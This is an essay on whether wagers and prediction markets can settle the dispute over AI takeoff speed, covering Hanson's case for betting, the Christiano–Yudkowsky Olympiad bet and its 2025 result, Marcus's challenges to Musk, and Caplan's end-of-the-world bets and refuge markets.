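# Can bets and prediction markets settle the disagreement over AI takeoff speed?

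## The takeoff disagreement and Robin Hanson's case for betting on it

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Among people who expect AI to get that far, some expect the transition to take hours and others years, and much of their advice to governments and laboratories depends on the speed they expect. If it took years, weaker systems would have time to transform the economy, and to fail in ways people could learn from, before anything vastly superhuman existed, whereas a jump within days would give almost no warning.

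Takeoff speed is different from a timeline, which is the date at which a given AI capability arrives. A fast or slow takeoff could come early or late. AI might reach human ability in 2060 and far surpass it over a weekend, or reach it in 2028 and take a decade to surpass it by as much. People still confuse the two, partly because a bet needs a date as its deadline.

### Three expectations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a fast takeoff, or "foom", in which AI becomes vastly superhuman within hours to weeks. He thinks an AI that is good enough at programming would improve its own design, and each improved version would be better at finding the next improvement. He also expects the jump to be local, with one system in one project pulling ahead of all others. He thinks the gap between weak and strong AI consists mostly of a few deep insights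 into algorithms, which a machine could find without first acquiring a lot of hardware. As a precedent, he cites human evolution, which added a fairly small number of genes to something like a chimpanzee and produced a creature that could build nuclear plants, with no intermediate animal that could build a tenth of one.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, agrees that machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster, but he doubts that any single project would get far ahead of the others. He expects progress to come gradually, through thousands of small innovations that firms copy, buy and sell, so that AIs, their owners and the wider economy speed up together.

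Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a slow takeoff, a transition lasting years in which weaker AI already transforms the economy. He made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, a prediction Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated. Output growing at a steady annual rate g doubles in n years when (1 + g)^n = 2, so doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, a doubling takes more than twenty years. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore mean growth at about six times the recent rate.

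Yudkowsky accepted the test, on the condition that an AI taking apart the solar system in a few days counts as a one-year doubling. He was then happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, because he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone abruptly died. He objected to Christiano's remark that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact *sooner*. Yudkowsky answered that the impact comes sooner relative to superintelligence, but not necessarily relative to today. The remark again mixes up takeoff speed and timelines, even though it is part of the definition meant to separate them.

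### What odds and prices reveal

Someone who risks $1 to win $4 comes out ahead on average only if the chance of winning exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. An accepted bet therefore shows that the taker thinks the event is more than 20% likely and the opponent thinks it is less likely than that, but it doesn't reveal either side's exact estimate.

A prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, combines many such bets into one number. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) explains the mechanism using rain as an example. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains on Monday and the other pays $10 if it does not, so the bank runs no risk because exactly one of them will pay. Holders then trade the coupons separately. If the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain. Anyone who thinks the chance is 50% expects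 the coupon to pay $5 on average, so they have a reason to buy it at $3.20, and their buying pushes the price up.

An outcome should shift belief between two views only if it was more probable under one than the other. The likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability under one view divided by its probability under the other, measures how large the shift should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that world growth has a 40% chance of passing 6% in some year before 2035 under the slow-takeoff view, and a 10% chance under the foom view. If growth does pass 6%, the ratio is four to one in favor of slow takeoff. A ratio of two to one is one bit of evidence, so four to one is two bits, and a reader who began at even odds should now give slow takeoff 80%. If growth doesn't pass 6% in that period, the ratio is 90 to 60 in favor of foom, or about 0.6 bits, and the same reader should move only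 to 60% for foom. If the chance were 30% under both views, the reader should not move at all, however much money was bet on the outcome.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson (1996), in *Idea Futures*, dated his scheme for betting on science to the autumn of 1988, twenty years before he debated takeoff with Yudkowsky. He complained that academics are rewarded mainly for telling a good story and only incidentally for being right. He wanted markets on how scientific disputes would eventually be resolved, and a custom that people who assert things "put up or shut up" with at least a token bet. The economist Edward Leamer had published a similar scheme in 1986, which he described as half-baked. Hanson says in *Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal* that he came across it only years later.

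Hanson argues first that betting forces people to be precise. His example is Alfred Wegener, whose contemporaries dismissed his theory of continental drift as impossible. Had Wegener offered a token bet at 1 to 4, he would have been claiming at least a 20% chance of vindication, and his critics would have had to let that figure stand or bet against it, rather than just ridicule him. But interesting disputes tend to involve phrases that are hard to define, such as "far beyond human ability". Hanson replies that lawyers and scientists routinely learn careful wording, that bettors should prefer questions close to direct observation, and that a market can include "too vague to judge" among the possible answers. He admits that this last option fails if opinions never converge and nobody can ever tell that they won't. Christiano's doubling test shows that careful wording can work for takeoff, but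 the test gives a result only once takeoff is under way.

Hanson adds that prices pool knowledge scattered among many people, including inarticulate people and people without doctorates whom nobody would think to consult. He argues that rich or foolish traders won't swamp the informed ones, because a trader must risk money to move a price, careless traders lose it, and most people who play commodity markets lose their stake and quit within a year. If few people trade, he says, automated market-makers, which are programs always ready to buy or sell, can keep a small market going. The economist Anna Dreber and her colleagues later took the idea from Hanson's paper and ran markets on whether psychology findings would replicate. The markets worked well, according to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015). But replication studies produce results on a schedule, and Hanson concedes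 that slow questions are harder, because less information comes out each year and a trader who is right may wait decades for everyone else to notice.

Hanson also conceded in 1990 that few people would bet that nuclear war will destroy most of civilization. Few, he wrote, would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it. Many people in the takeoff dispute expect AI to bring ruin or abundance, and either would make the winnings of little use to the winner.

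Finally, Hanson treats a refusal to bet as informative. His example is Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of long-term weather, who was winning 80% of some 25 bets a month against a bookmaker that took its odds from the British weather service. The service would not make even token bets with him, and Hanson thought Corbyn had earned a hearing. Hanson found it hard to believe that sincere people who dislike risk could not spare $10 a year, and if they feared a poor public score, "perhaps they should not act so opinionated." But the same paper also gives a good reason to refuse: a stranger who proposes a bet on an odd subject may well have worded it as a trap, so it is sensible to decline even when the bet looks like a sure thing. Hanson thinks this matters less where many traders have already examined the claim. A private challenge about AI, with terms written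 by one side, is much closer to the stranger's offer, so onlookers should not infer much if it goes unanswered.

### The 2008 debate, scored afterwards

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and debated it in person in 2011. The collected text is about 700 pages long. In 2023 a reviewer searched it for predictions that could by then be checked.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's call |
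|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts about the world, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, programmed AI or computer emulations of scanned human brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Will AI projects easily share what their systems learn, and their improvements? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| What matters more, algorithms or computing power? | Algorithms; a 2008 desktop might be enough | Computing power and accumulated content | Hanson |
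| How much does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Little, given the right design | A great deal | Unclear |

Each side can cite an example on the last question. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky cited it as evidence for his view. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools might progress quickly that way. Large language models, which learn from a sizable share of everything people have written, seem to fit Hanson's view better.

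The reviewer put Hanson a little ahead overall, but other readers immediately disagreed. One thought Yudkowsky won the question about sharing, because two separately trained language models cannot easily exchange what they know, and another thought Yudkowsky did better in general. Readers of the same debate could keep disagreeing about who won because the debaters had never written down what would count as losing. The reviewer also complained that it was painful to find clear predictions in so much text, which supports Hanson's case for betting but is also partly a criticism of Hanson's own writing.

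The scores are only indirect evidence about takeoff speed. If progress needs vast computing power, an AI in a basement cannot improve itself overnight without getting hold of more machines. If improvements spread easily, a leading project will struggle to keep its lead. Both points count against a sudden local jump, but neither rules out that an AI in a very large data center could reach a threshold beyond which progress is very fast.

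### Hanson's own wagers

Hanson put money on his view in late 2014, when Elon Musk and others were warning of rapid change. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) reasoned that software able to take over many more jobs would greatly increase demand for computers. Computer and electronics hardware made up 1.56% of the US economy in 2012, and he offered 20-to-1 odds that the share would not rise above 5% by 2025. One person accepted, for $50. He also offered odds against a surge in computing degrees. In a larger bet, he staked $1,200 against Chris Hallquist's $100 that labor's share of US income, then about 58%, would not fall below 40% by 2025. On January 1, 2025, Hanson wrote that he had won and that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found."

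At those stakes, the bet made sense for Hanson only if he thought the fall was less than 7.7% likely, and for Hallquist only if he thought it was more likely than that. Suppose Hanson's figure was 2% and Hallquist's was 20%. Hanson was then very likely to win on either estimate. He would have given the actual outcome, no fall, a 98% chance and Hallquist would have given it 80%, so the result favors Hanson's estimate by a ratio of about 1.2 to one, or 0.3 bits. It is even weaker evidence against foom, because people who believe in foom expect wages and hardware sales to look ordinary until it happens. The result counts only against those who also expected foom before 2025.

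### Gary Marcus's public bets

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a noted skeptic of generative AI, has been issuing challenges of this kind since 2022. Musk had said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the power and flexibility of the human mind, would most likely exist by 2029. Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against it, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched him, and other backers brought the pool to $500,000. Under the terms that Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, published, AI would have to manage three of five tasks:

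- follow a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- convert ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk did not accept Marcus's offers to bet against his AI forecasts. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million, then relayed a $10 million offer from the investor Damion Hankejh in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. In August 2026, Musk predicted superhuman AI at everything digital by the end of 2027, and Marcus offered another $1 million bet. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) reported that Musk had not responded either time. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor rated Musk's 2024 forecast "mostly false," but noted that AI's uneven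 abilities make it hard to judge.

Wadhwa and Marcus argued, as Hanson would recommend, that Musk should bet if he believes what he says, and admit to guessing if he won't. But they also called half a million dollars "chump change" for him. Hanson's standard was a stake proportional to a person's wealth and to the fuss they are making, and by that standard the challenge could reveal very little about Musk, whether or not he accepted.

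Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to terms with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, announced their bet on ten tasks, none of them physical. They kept four of the 2022 tasks and dropped the cooking one. The six new tasks were to write accurate obituaries and short biographies, learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, write legal briefs without invented cases, and, with little or no human help, produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. If AI systems can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel acceptable to both men decides.

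The threshold of eight is steep because only seven of the tasks are below prize-winning level, so Brundage cannot win unless AI completes at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. At 10 to 1, he should accept only if he thinks AI has more than a 91% chance of completing eight. Marcus need only think the chance is less than 91%, which is why the announcement includes a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Even for Brundage, the 91% figure is weak evidence of belief. Both men pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so they have staked only the choice of charity and some pride.

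Early on, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on Metaculus, a platform that pools probability estimates without trading. At the end of 2025 Taylor judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four of the ten. In September 2026 Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero." This is his own count rather than a panel's ruling, and AI's progress in mathematics casts some doubt on it. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not be able to write papers fit for a top journal within five years. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported that he had conceded by August 2026. By late 2026 a panel could at least debate whether AI had passed the proof-conversion task, and perhaps the one about discoveries.

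If Brundage wins, Yudkowsky can say that broadly capable AI arrived shortly before a foom, and Christiano can say that it arrived early in a four-year doubling. If Marcus wins, both can predict later dates without changing their views on takeoff speed. Either result is about as likely under fast takeoff as under slow takeoff, so it does little to settle which is right. Litt's early concession likewise changed expected dates more than anything else.

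The Brundage list could have been used for a bet on speed, since it includes both tasks that ordinary adults can do and tasks that only the most capable people can do. The time between machines mastering the first kind and the second would roughly measure one part of takeoff. But the bet depends only on how many tasks machines can do on a single date. To bet on speed, the two sides must disagree about something measurable that will happen before takeoff, while the loser can still pay. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for such a disagreement in 2021.

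## Christiano and Yudkowsky's search for a bet, and the one they made

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds in a chat channel, objecting line by line, and Christiano joined him that evening. They returned to the subject several times before the end of November, with other researchers taking part. Christiano wanted bets almost from the start. Yudkowsky had written that people who accept arguments like Hanson's get "caught flatfooted" by systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Christiano thought that was nonsense, since neither had surprised him much. He offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology Yudkowsky chose, but they looked for many hours and made only one bet.

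### Why near-term disagreements were hard to find

Yudkowsky had an explanation for the difficulty, which can be set out as three premises:

1. Both men know that good short-range forecasters extend current trends, so both will do that, whatever they expect later.
2. His own confident claims are about what happens after AI crosses a certain threshold of generality or self-improvement.
3. Before the threshold, his view allows trends to hold and allows them to break, and it doesn't tell him which.

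If all three are true, then on most bets that pay out before the threshold, either both men will take the same side or the outcome will depend on something unrelated to takeoff. Yudkowsky compares the threshold to the one in a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each fission sets off 0.999 further fissions on average, but keeps growing if each sets off 1.001. Someone who watched only that number would see it rise steadily right up to the explosion.

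He also imagined how a particular bet would fall through. It would concern how long AI takes to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them, which is about as close to takeoff speed as a near-term question can get. If that time had been shrinking, Christiano would bet that the trend would continue. Yudkowsky would protest that this was *his* trend, and that a gradualist should have expected the time to stay constant. Christiano would answer that he gets to follow trends too, and nobody would be left to bet against it.

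Christiano was willing to accept that they might agree about everything observable and differ only about the end. But he said Yudkowsky would then have to stop counting AlphaGo and GPT-3 as vindication, because an outcome to which they both assigned the same probability is not evidence for either view. He also doubted that they agreed about everything observable. If Yudkowsky thinks startling jumps are common, he should give them higher probabilities than Christiano does. Christiano gave the example of five possible surprises, each of which Yudkowsky puts at 20% and Christiano at 5%. If none of them happens, Christiano had given that result a 77% chance and Yudkowsky 33%, so it is a little over one bit of evidence for Christiano.

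This seems right as a complaint about claiming credit for the past, but it doesn't show that there is no threshold. A person could be correct about the threshold and make no unusual predictions about the years before it, though then those years can't earn them any trust. Yudkowsky pointed out that the same rule applies to Christiano, who had not publicly forecast GPT-3 either.

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, suggested choosing a basket of benchmarks, plotting each one's trend against model size, and betting on how many would break upward within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed that a basket would show the disagreement better than any single question. But he worried about how they would define a "break", and he expected measured trends to hold partly because researchers tune their systems to the measurements. He thought people's own sense of how intelligent a system is would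 be harder to fool but also much harder to measure and bet on, and they never agreed on a basket.

Two exchanges got further. In one, Christiano said that as AI fields became more crowded, he would be increasingly surprised by any clever idea that helped more than spending four times as much on computing. This bears on takeoff because a small team can leap ahead of everyone only if single ideas help that much. He then checked the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and found that the design reduced the computing needed by roughly 10 times on one translation benchmark and 100 times on another. He counted this against his own view, and said that a tenfold gain by DeepMind over Google Brain in translation the next year would also count significantly against it. Yudkowsky was pleased to have found something Christiano's view ruled out, but he doubted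 that companies would publish the figures needed to settle the question for expensive models.

In the other exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari games from very little play, might "straight-up" falsify Christiano's view. The writer Gwern Branwen then estimated that it needed about a quarter as much play as the best comparable system, which is roughly normal progress for two years. Yudkowsky conceded the point to Christiano.

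People later argued over whether Yudkowsky had been avoiding bets. The alignment researcher Alex Turner complained that Christiano's attempts to arrange bets had almost entirely failed, and that the one resulting bet was weak and had little to do with the dispute. A defender replied that Yudkowsky thinks the eventual outcome is easier to predict than the path to it, and that he had repeatedly offered to bet against a list of Christiano's predictions. Turner answered that this left Christiano to take all the risk, while Yudkowsky judged him against a baseline that existed only in his own head.

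"Avoiding" seems too strong. Yudkowsky spent hours on the search and named several events that would make him think he was living in the world Christiano predicted, including $10 trillion spent on training a single model and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. But he admitted that these events gave only Christiano a way to win, and he rarely attached a probability. Turner's criticism is fair to that extent, because calculating a likelihood ratio requires a probability from each side.

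### The Riemann hypothesis

Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave numbers for one candidate bet, on when a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859, about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yudkowsky suggested a machine proof as an example of a feat that could come while the economy still looked ordinary. Christiano put a one-in-three chance on an automated proof coming before world output grew at a sustained 7% a year.

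AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026. World growth is far below 7%; in January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.3% for the year. So the event that Christiano gave a one-in-three chance has happened.

This counts as only a small win for Yudkowsky. Christiano had at first guessed that Yudkowsky's figure would be above 90%, but Yudkowsky corrected him. He was confident that 7% growth would not come before the world ended, but much less confident about the proof. He gave about 40% for a proof before the end of the world if the end came within five years or so, and 65% if it took longer. His event, unlike Christiano's, included a proof that came after growth reached 7% but before the end, so his probability for Christiano's event can't have been higher than 40 to 65%. Dividing those figures by Christiano's one third gives a likelihood ratio between 1.2 and just under 2, or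 at most about one bit.

The true value is probably lower. In his next message Christiano said that a proof would not surprise him much, since 7% growth comes fairly near the end of his own story, leaving plenty of time for a proof first. If he had raised his probability from one third to a half, the proof would provide at most 0.4 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky suspected that the hypothesis might be an unfairly good target for existing methods, and that AI might prove it while still lacking ideas it would need for general intelligence. And a four-year doubling of world output could still begin next year.

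### Three other markers from 2021

The transcripts contain other statements that people can now compare with events, though neither man offered them as the terms of a bet.

The first concerns money. Yudkowsky said that if investment in a single model went past $50 billion, the world would start to feel a little more like the one Christiano expected. Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected trillions before the end. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it for AI data centers.

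The second concerns Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing computer code. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year, then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year at its current rate.

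The last is the pace of AI research. Christiano expected AI at some point to double the speed of the whole field, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. The nearest thing to a test is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

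| Marker | Said in 2021 | 2026 figure | Whose view it fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI | Christiano: trillions before the end. Yudkowsky: over $50 billion on one model would feel more like Christiano's world | About $650 billion planned by four companies, across many models | Christiano's |
| Coding-tool revenue | Christiano: under $10 million a year, then doubling annually | Over $2.5 billion a year for one product | Yudkowsky's, slightly |
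| AI doubling the pace of AI research | Christiano: the whole field runs twice as fast, before any takeover | About twice as fast at one company, mostly because of AI | Christiano's, so far |

Christiano's guess about Codex implies at most $320 million by 2026, even if the doubling began in 2021, and a single product has reached about eight times that. This fits an expectation of jumps or stagnation better than one of smooth growth. Yudkowsky had said that if he were to bet on a jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated business like coding. But Christiano's guess was offhand, and it underestimated the economic impact of AI before takeoff. Since his view predicts a lot of such impact, the error does little to discredit it.

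Of the three estimates, METR's is the most relevant to takeoff speed and the hardest to interpret. It covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI's own contribution also comes to somewhat less than a doubling. The estimate still supports Christiano's claim that AI would automate AI research gradually. But partial automation is consistent with Yudkowsky's reply that AI doing *all* of the research sounded like something from after the end of the world. Both men would expect research to speed up before a takeoff. They disagree about how long the next few doublings will take, which nobody has measured yet.

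### The Olympiad bet

The bet they made came out of a comment thread in November 2021. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high school students, who try to solve six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. The IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by AI researchers, asks for an AI that can win a gold medal under those conditions. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if an AI did so in 2024, whereas Christiano would have been very surprised. When Yudkowsky was told that Metaculus forecasters gave this about an 8% chance for 2025, he doubled it to "at least 16%."

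Christiano began at 1% for 2024 and under 4% for the end of 2025. He raised his estimate to 8% after looking through old problems and medal thresholds and seeing that solving four of the six problems had sometimes been enough for gold. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which he published in February 2022, gives the final terms. Christiano put the chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 in most years. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that. They staked their reputations rather than money.

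If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of evidence for his view, because he had given that outcome 16/8 = 2 times the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92/84 = 1.095 times the probability Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky therefore had little to lose. Onlookers were also unlikely to learn much, since the bet was worth about a twentieth of a bit when averaged over the two outcomes by either man's probabilities. Christiano at first suggested that a reader who trusted both men equally should give Yudkowsky double weight if he won. He moved this to a footnote after a commenter objected that a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, given how little thought either man had put into the question.

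Christiano also wrote down beforehand how a gold medal might change his estimates. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", his term for a fast one, from 30% to 50%. The second increase would be because a medal would suggest that progress depends more on whether people make the effort than on gradual increases in model size. Going from 30% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 2.3, so he was prepared to treat the medal as more than one bit of evidence about takeoff speed.

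His list of what it would leave open sits awkwardly beside that figure:

- deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems
- whether trends are a good guide, since there was hardly any trend to extend
- whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving
- whether investors pour money into valuable areas before takeoff, since theorem proving wasn't one

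That list includes most of their dispute about takeoff. He said that many other questions do bear on these points, but that the two of them had failed to find one they disagreed on.

### The result

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Both models solved the first five problems but not the sixth, so Christiano was right about the hardest problem, though wrong about the medal. He confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

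Shortly before the contest, Christiano had posted detailed rules for when he would concede the bet. He posted them on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, in a market about the bet called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist in its final form before July 15, 2025, keep to the contestants' time limits, and earn gold counting only fully correct answers. A company could not enter a hundred systems and report the best. Christiano had also noticed an ambiguity in the original exchange. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which might allow attempts at the problems months later. Christiano said he would have given that version about 10%, which would have made Yudkowsky's win worth 0.7 bits instead of one. Because the medals came in July, they did not have to settle which version they had bet on.

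In the same post Christiano noted that he had raised his estimate within a week of first giving it, after reading old exams rather than seeing any progress in AI. If he had stayed at 4%, the same result would have earned Yudkowsky two bits instead of one. This suggests that the bet partly tested how well Christiano remembered the contest. He didn't think this explained most of his loss, though. Public progress in mathematical AI had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

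Traders on Manifold were unsure until OpenAI's announcement. The price was around 69% in July 2024, after DeepMind's systems solved four of that year's six problems and reached a silver-medal score. On July 12, 2025, days before the exam, it was 45%. It jumped to 93% after the announcement, and the market then resolved YES.

Real-money markets on what looked like the same event had stricter rules, so people could correctly predict that an AI would win gold and still lose their bets. Polymarket's contract, on which traders staked about $1 million, paid out only if the IMO Grand Challenge or a separate prize for mathematical AI showed that an AI had won. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their system as open source before the first day of the contest, but the winning models were private. By the last trades, a YES contract was nearly worthless, selling for a tenth of a cent.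 Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* relied on similar authorities. Traders on a second Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, had noticed that real-money prices were near 30% when Manifold's was near 70%, and guessed that the open-source rule explained the gap. The Polymarket price reflected the chance that an AI would win under the contract's rules, rather than the chance that any AI would reach gold standard.

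Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals themselves showed little. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated the difficulty of the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25, and that of problem 6 at 50, a level he calls "brutal." Google had announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and its specialized AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 contest. The 2025 exam had no problems in the range where a new ability would have shown up. Epoch AI was impressed by the models' reliability, because each had a single attempt at each proof and left no logical gaps in the five it completed.

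That argument is about how much changed between May and July 2025, but the bet was about change after February 2022, so Yudkowsky still won. The argument does weaken the case for Christiano's move from 30% to 50%. He had imagined sudden progress in a neglected field once someone made the effort. Instead, mathematical AI reached silver a year before gold, learned to solve harder problems in between, and reached gold through general-purpose language models at two of the best-funded laboratories in the world. Christiano lost the bet because of when AI reached gold, but the progress leading up to it looked much like what his view of takeoff would suggest.

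A better test came up in the first evening's conversation. Christiano said that Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply AI would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better, while he himself expected it to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. In mathematics, AI took 28 months to go from a silver medal at a school contest to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the last 16 of those months came after it failed problem 6. That is far longer than the weeks a foom would take, but it may be shorter than Christiano meant by "slowly". Neither man had named a number of months, and Christiano had said at the time that he wasn't sure they could get a bet out of it.

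## Bets on explosive growth and on the end of the world, and what interest rates imply

Someone who expects sudden doom, as Yudkowsky does, gains nothing by winning an ordinary bet on it, because they would be dead when the winnings came due. The bet can still work if the other side pays up front.

### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before January 1, 2030. Under the terms Caplan published, Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date. If Yudkowsky is right, he will have had an extra $100 to spend in the meantime.

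If p is the chance of doom by 2030, Caplan gives up $100 for an expected $200 × (1 − p). If money earned nothing elsewhere, he would break even at p = 50%. At a real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) of 2% a year, his $100 would grow to about $129 in thirteen years, so he would break even when 200 × (1 − p) = 129, or p = 35%. At 5.5%, the $100 would double without any bet. Caplan therefore regarded the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

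It would be natural to infer that Yudkowsky put doom by 2030 above 35%, but he said otherwise in a comment under the announcement. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one of them against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his. Half-jokingly, he wanted to put Caplan's winning streak to work on the world's survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm opinion. (The AlphaGo loss also sits badly with his later complaint that people who think like Hanson were the ones it caught out.)

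Greg Colburn was the next person to take Caplan's terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reported paying Colburn $250, with $500, adjusted for inflation, to be repaid if the world survives to the same deadline. The break-even chance of doom is again 50% at a zero real rate. A 2% real rate lowers it only to about 46%, because the bet runs for less than four years. That rate is realistic, since FRED's *30-Year 3-7/8% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Bond, Due 4/15/2029* (2026) shows a yield of 2.1% in August. If the world survives, Colburn will have borrowed at more than 19% a year after inflation, so someone with the same fears and a good credit record would do better to borrow from a bank.

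The economist Scott Sumner made a similar point about the 2017 bet, asking how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage also goes unpaid if the world ends. The main difference is that the bet is public. As with any loan, the lender has to trust the borrower, and another commenter noted that Yudkowsky's credit might depend on how AI develops. The sums are also too small to show much conviction. Caplan says he has never met a "doomer" who borrows massively to enjoy the final years, and thinks they would if they believed their predictions. But lenders limit how much people can borrow, and someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% also sees a 50% chance of being left with the debt.

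The bet between Yudkowsky and Caplan doesn't bear on takeoff speed. Extinction in 2029 could come after a jump in AI capabilities over a weekend or at the end of a transition that took years, and Yudkowsky keeps the $100 in both cases. If humans are alive in 2030, Caplan wins, even if AI is doubling the economy every year.

### What goes wrong in a market, and three repairs

An ordinary prediction market pays after the event, so a contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2036 is worthless to its owner if that happens. Even a trader who is certain that it will happen has no reason to buy the contract except to resell it, which pushes the price below the true probability.

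Locked-up money distorts the price in the other direction. Suppose the contract trades at 30 cents and a trader is certain that humanity will survive. Betting against doom costs 70 cents and pays $1 in ten years, a return of 3.6% a year. Ten-year US Treasury bonds yielded 5.07% in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Unless the market pays interest on stakes, the trader will buy the bond instead of correcting the price.

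A sudden takeoff that people survive poses a different problem for bets. *Bets on an Extreme Future*, an essay about the outlook of Yudkowsky's institute, warns that the bettors and the currency may be gone or unrecognizable. A statistics agency might stop publishing the data series that decides the bet, or dollars might no longer buy anything scarce.

The simplest fix is a loan. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that making a loan due after the supposed date of doom is equivalent to betting against doom, and Caplan's bets work this way.

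*Bets on an Extreme Future* proposes betting now on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. A contract might pay out in 2028 according to the odds that forecasters then give for catastrophe by 2040, so that the winner gets the money while it is still useful. But this works only if evidence builds up before the event. In a foom, there may be no time between informed people becoming alarmed and the markets closing, so such a market could work well for a slow takeoff but miss a fast one.

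In Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposed his own solution: tickets for places in a shelter, which people could trade today and which should stay valuable until very close to the end. The shelter might be a mine with years of food and power, populated by forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty ticket holders. If disaster looks more likely, people should pay more for a ticket.

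Ticket prices also depend on interest rates and on how rich people are. So in *Compare Refuge, Resort* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson paired each shelter with an equally plain resort that offers no protection, and measured danger by how many resort tickets it takes to buy one shelter ticket. He also wanted tickets valid only if a government adopts a given policy, so that traders would show which policies they think are dangerous. He estimated that a shelter would cost under $14,000 per person per year. Shelter managers might turn ticket holders away, but he argued that prices remain useful as long as there is a substantial chance that holders will be let in.

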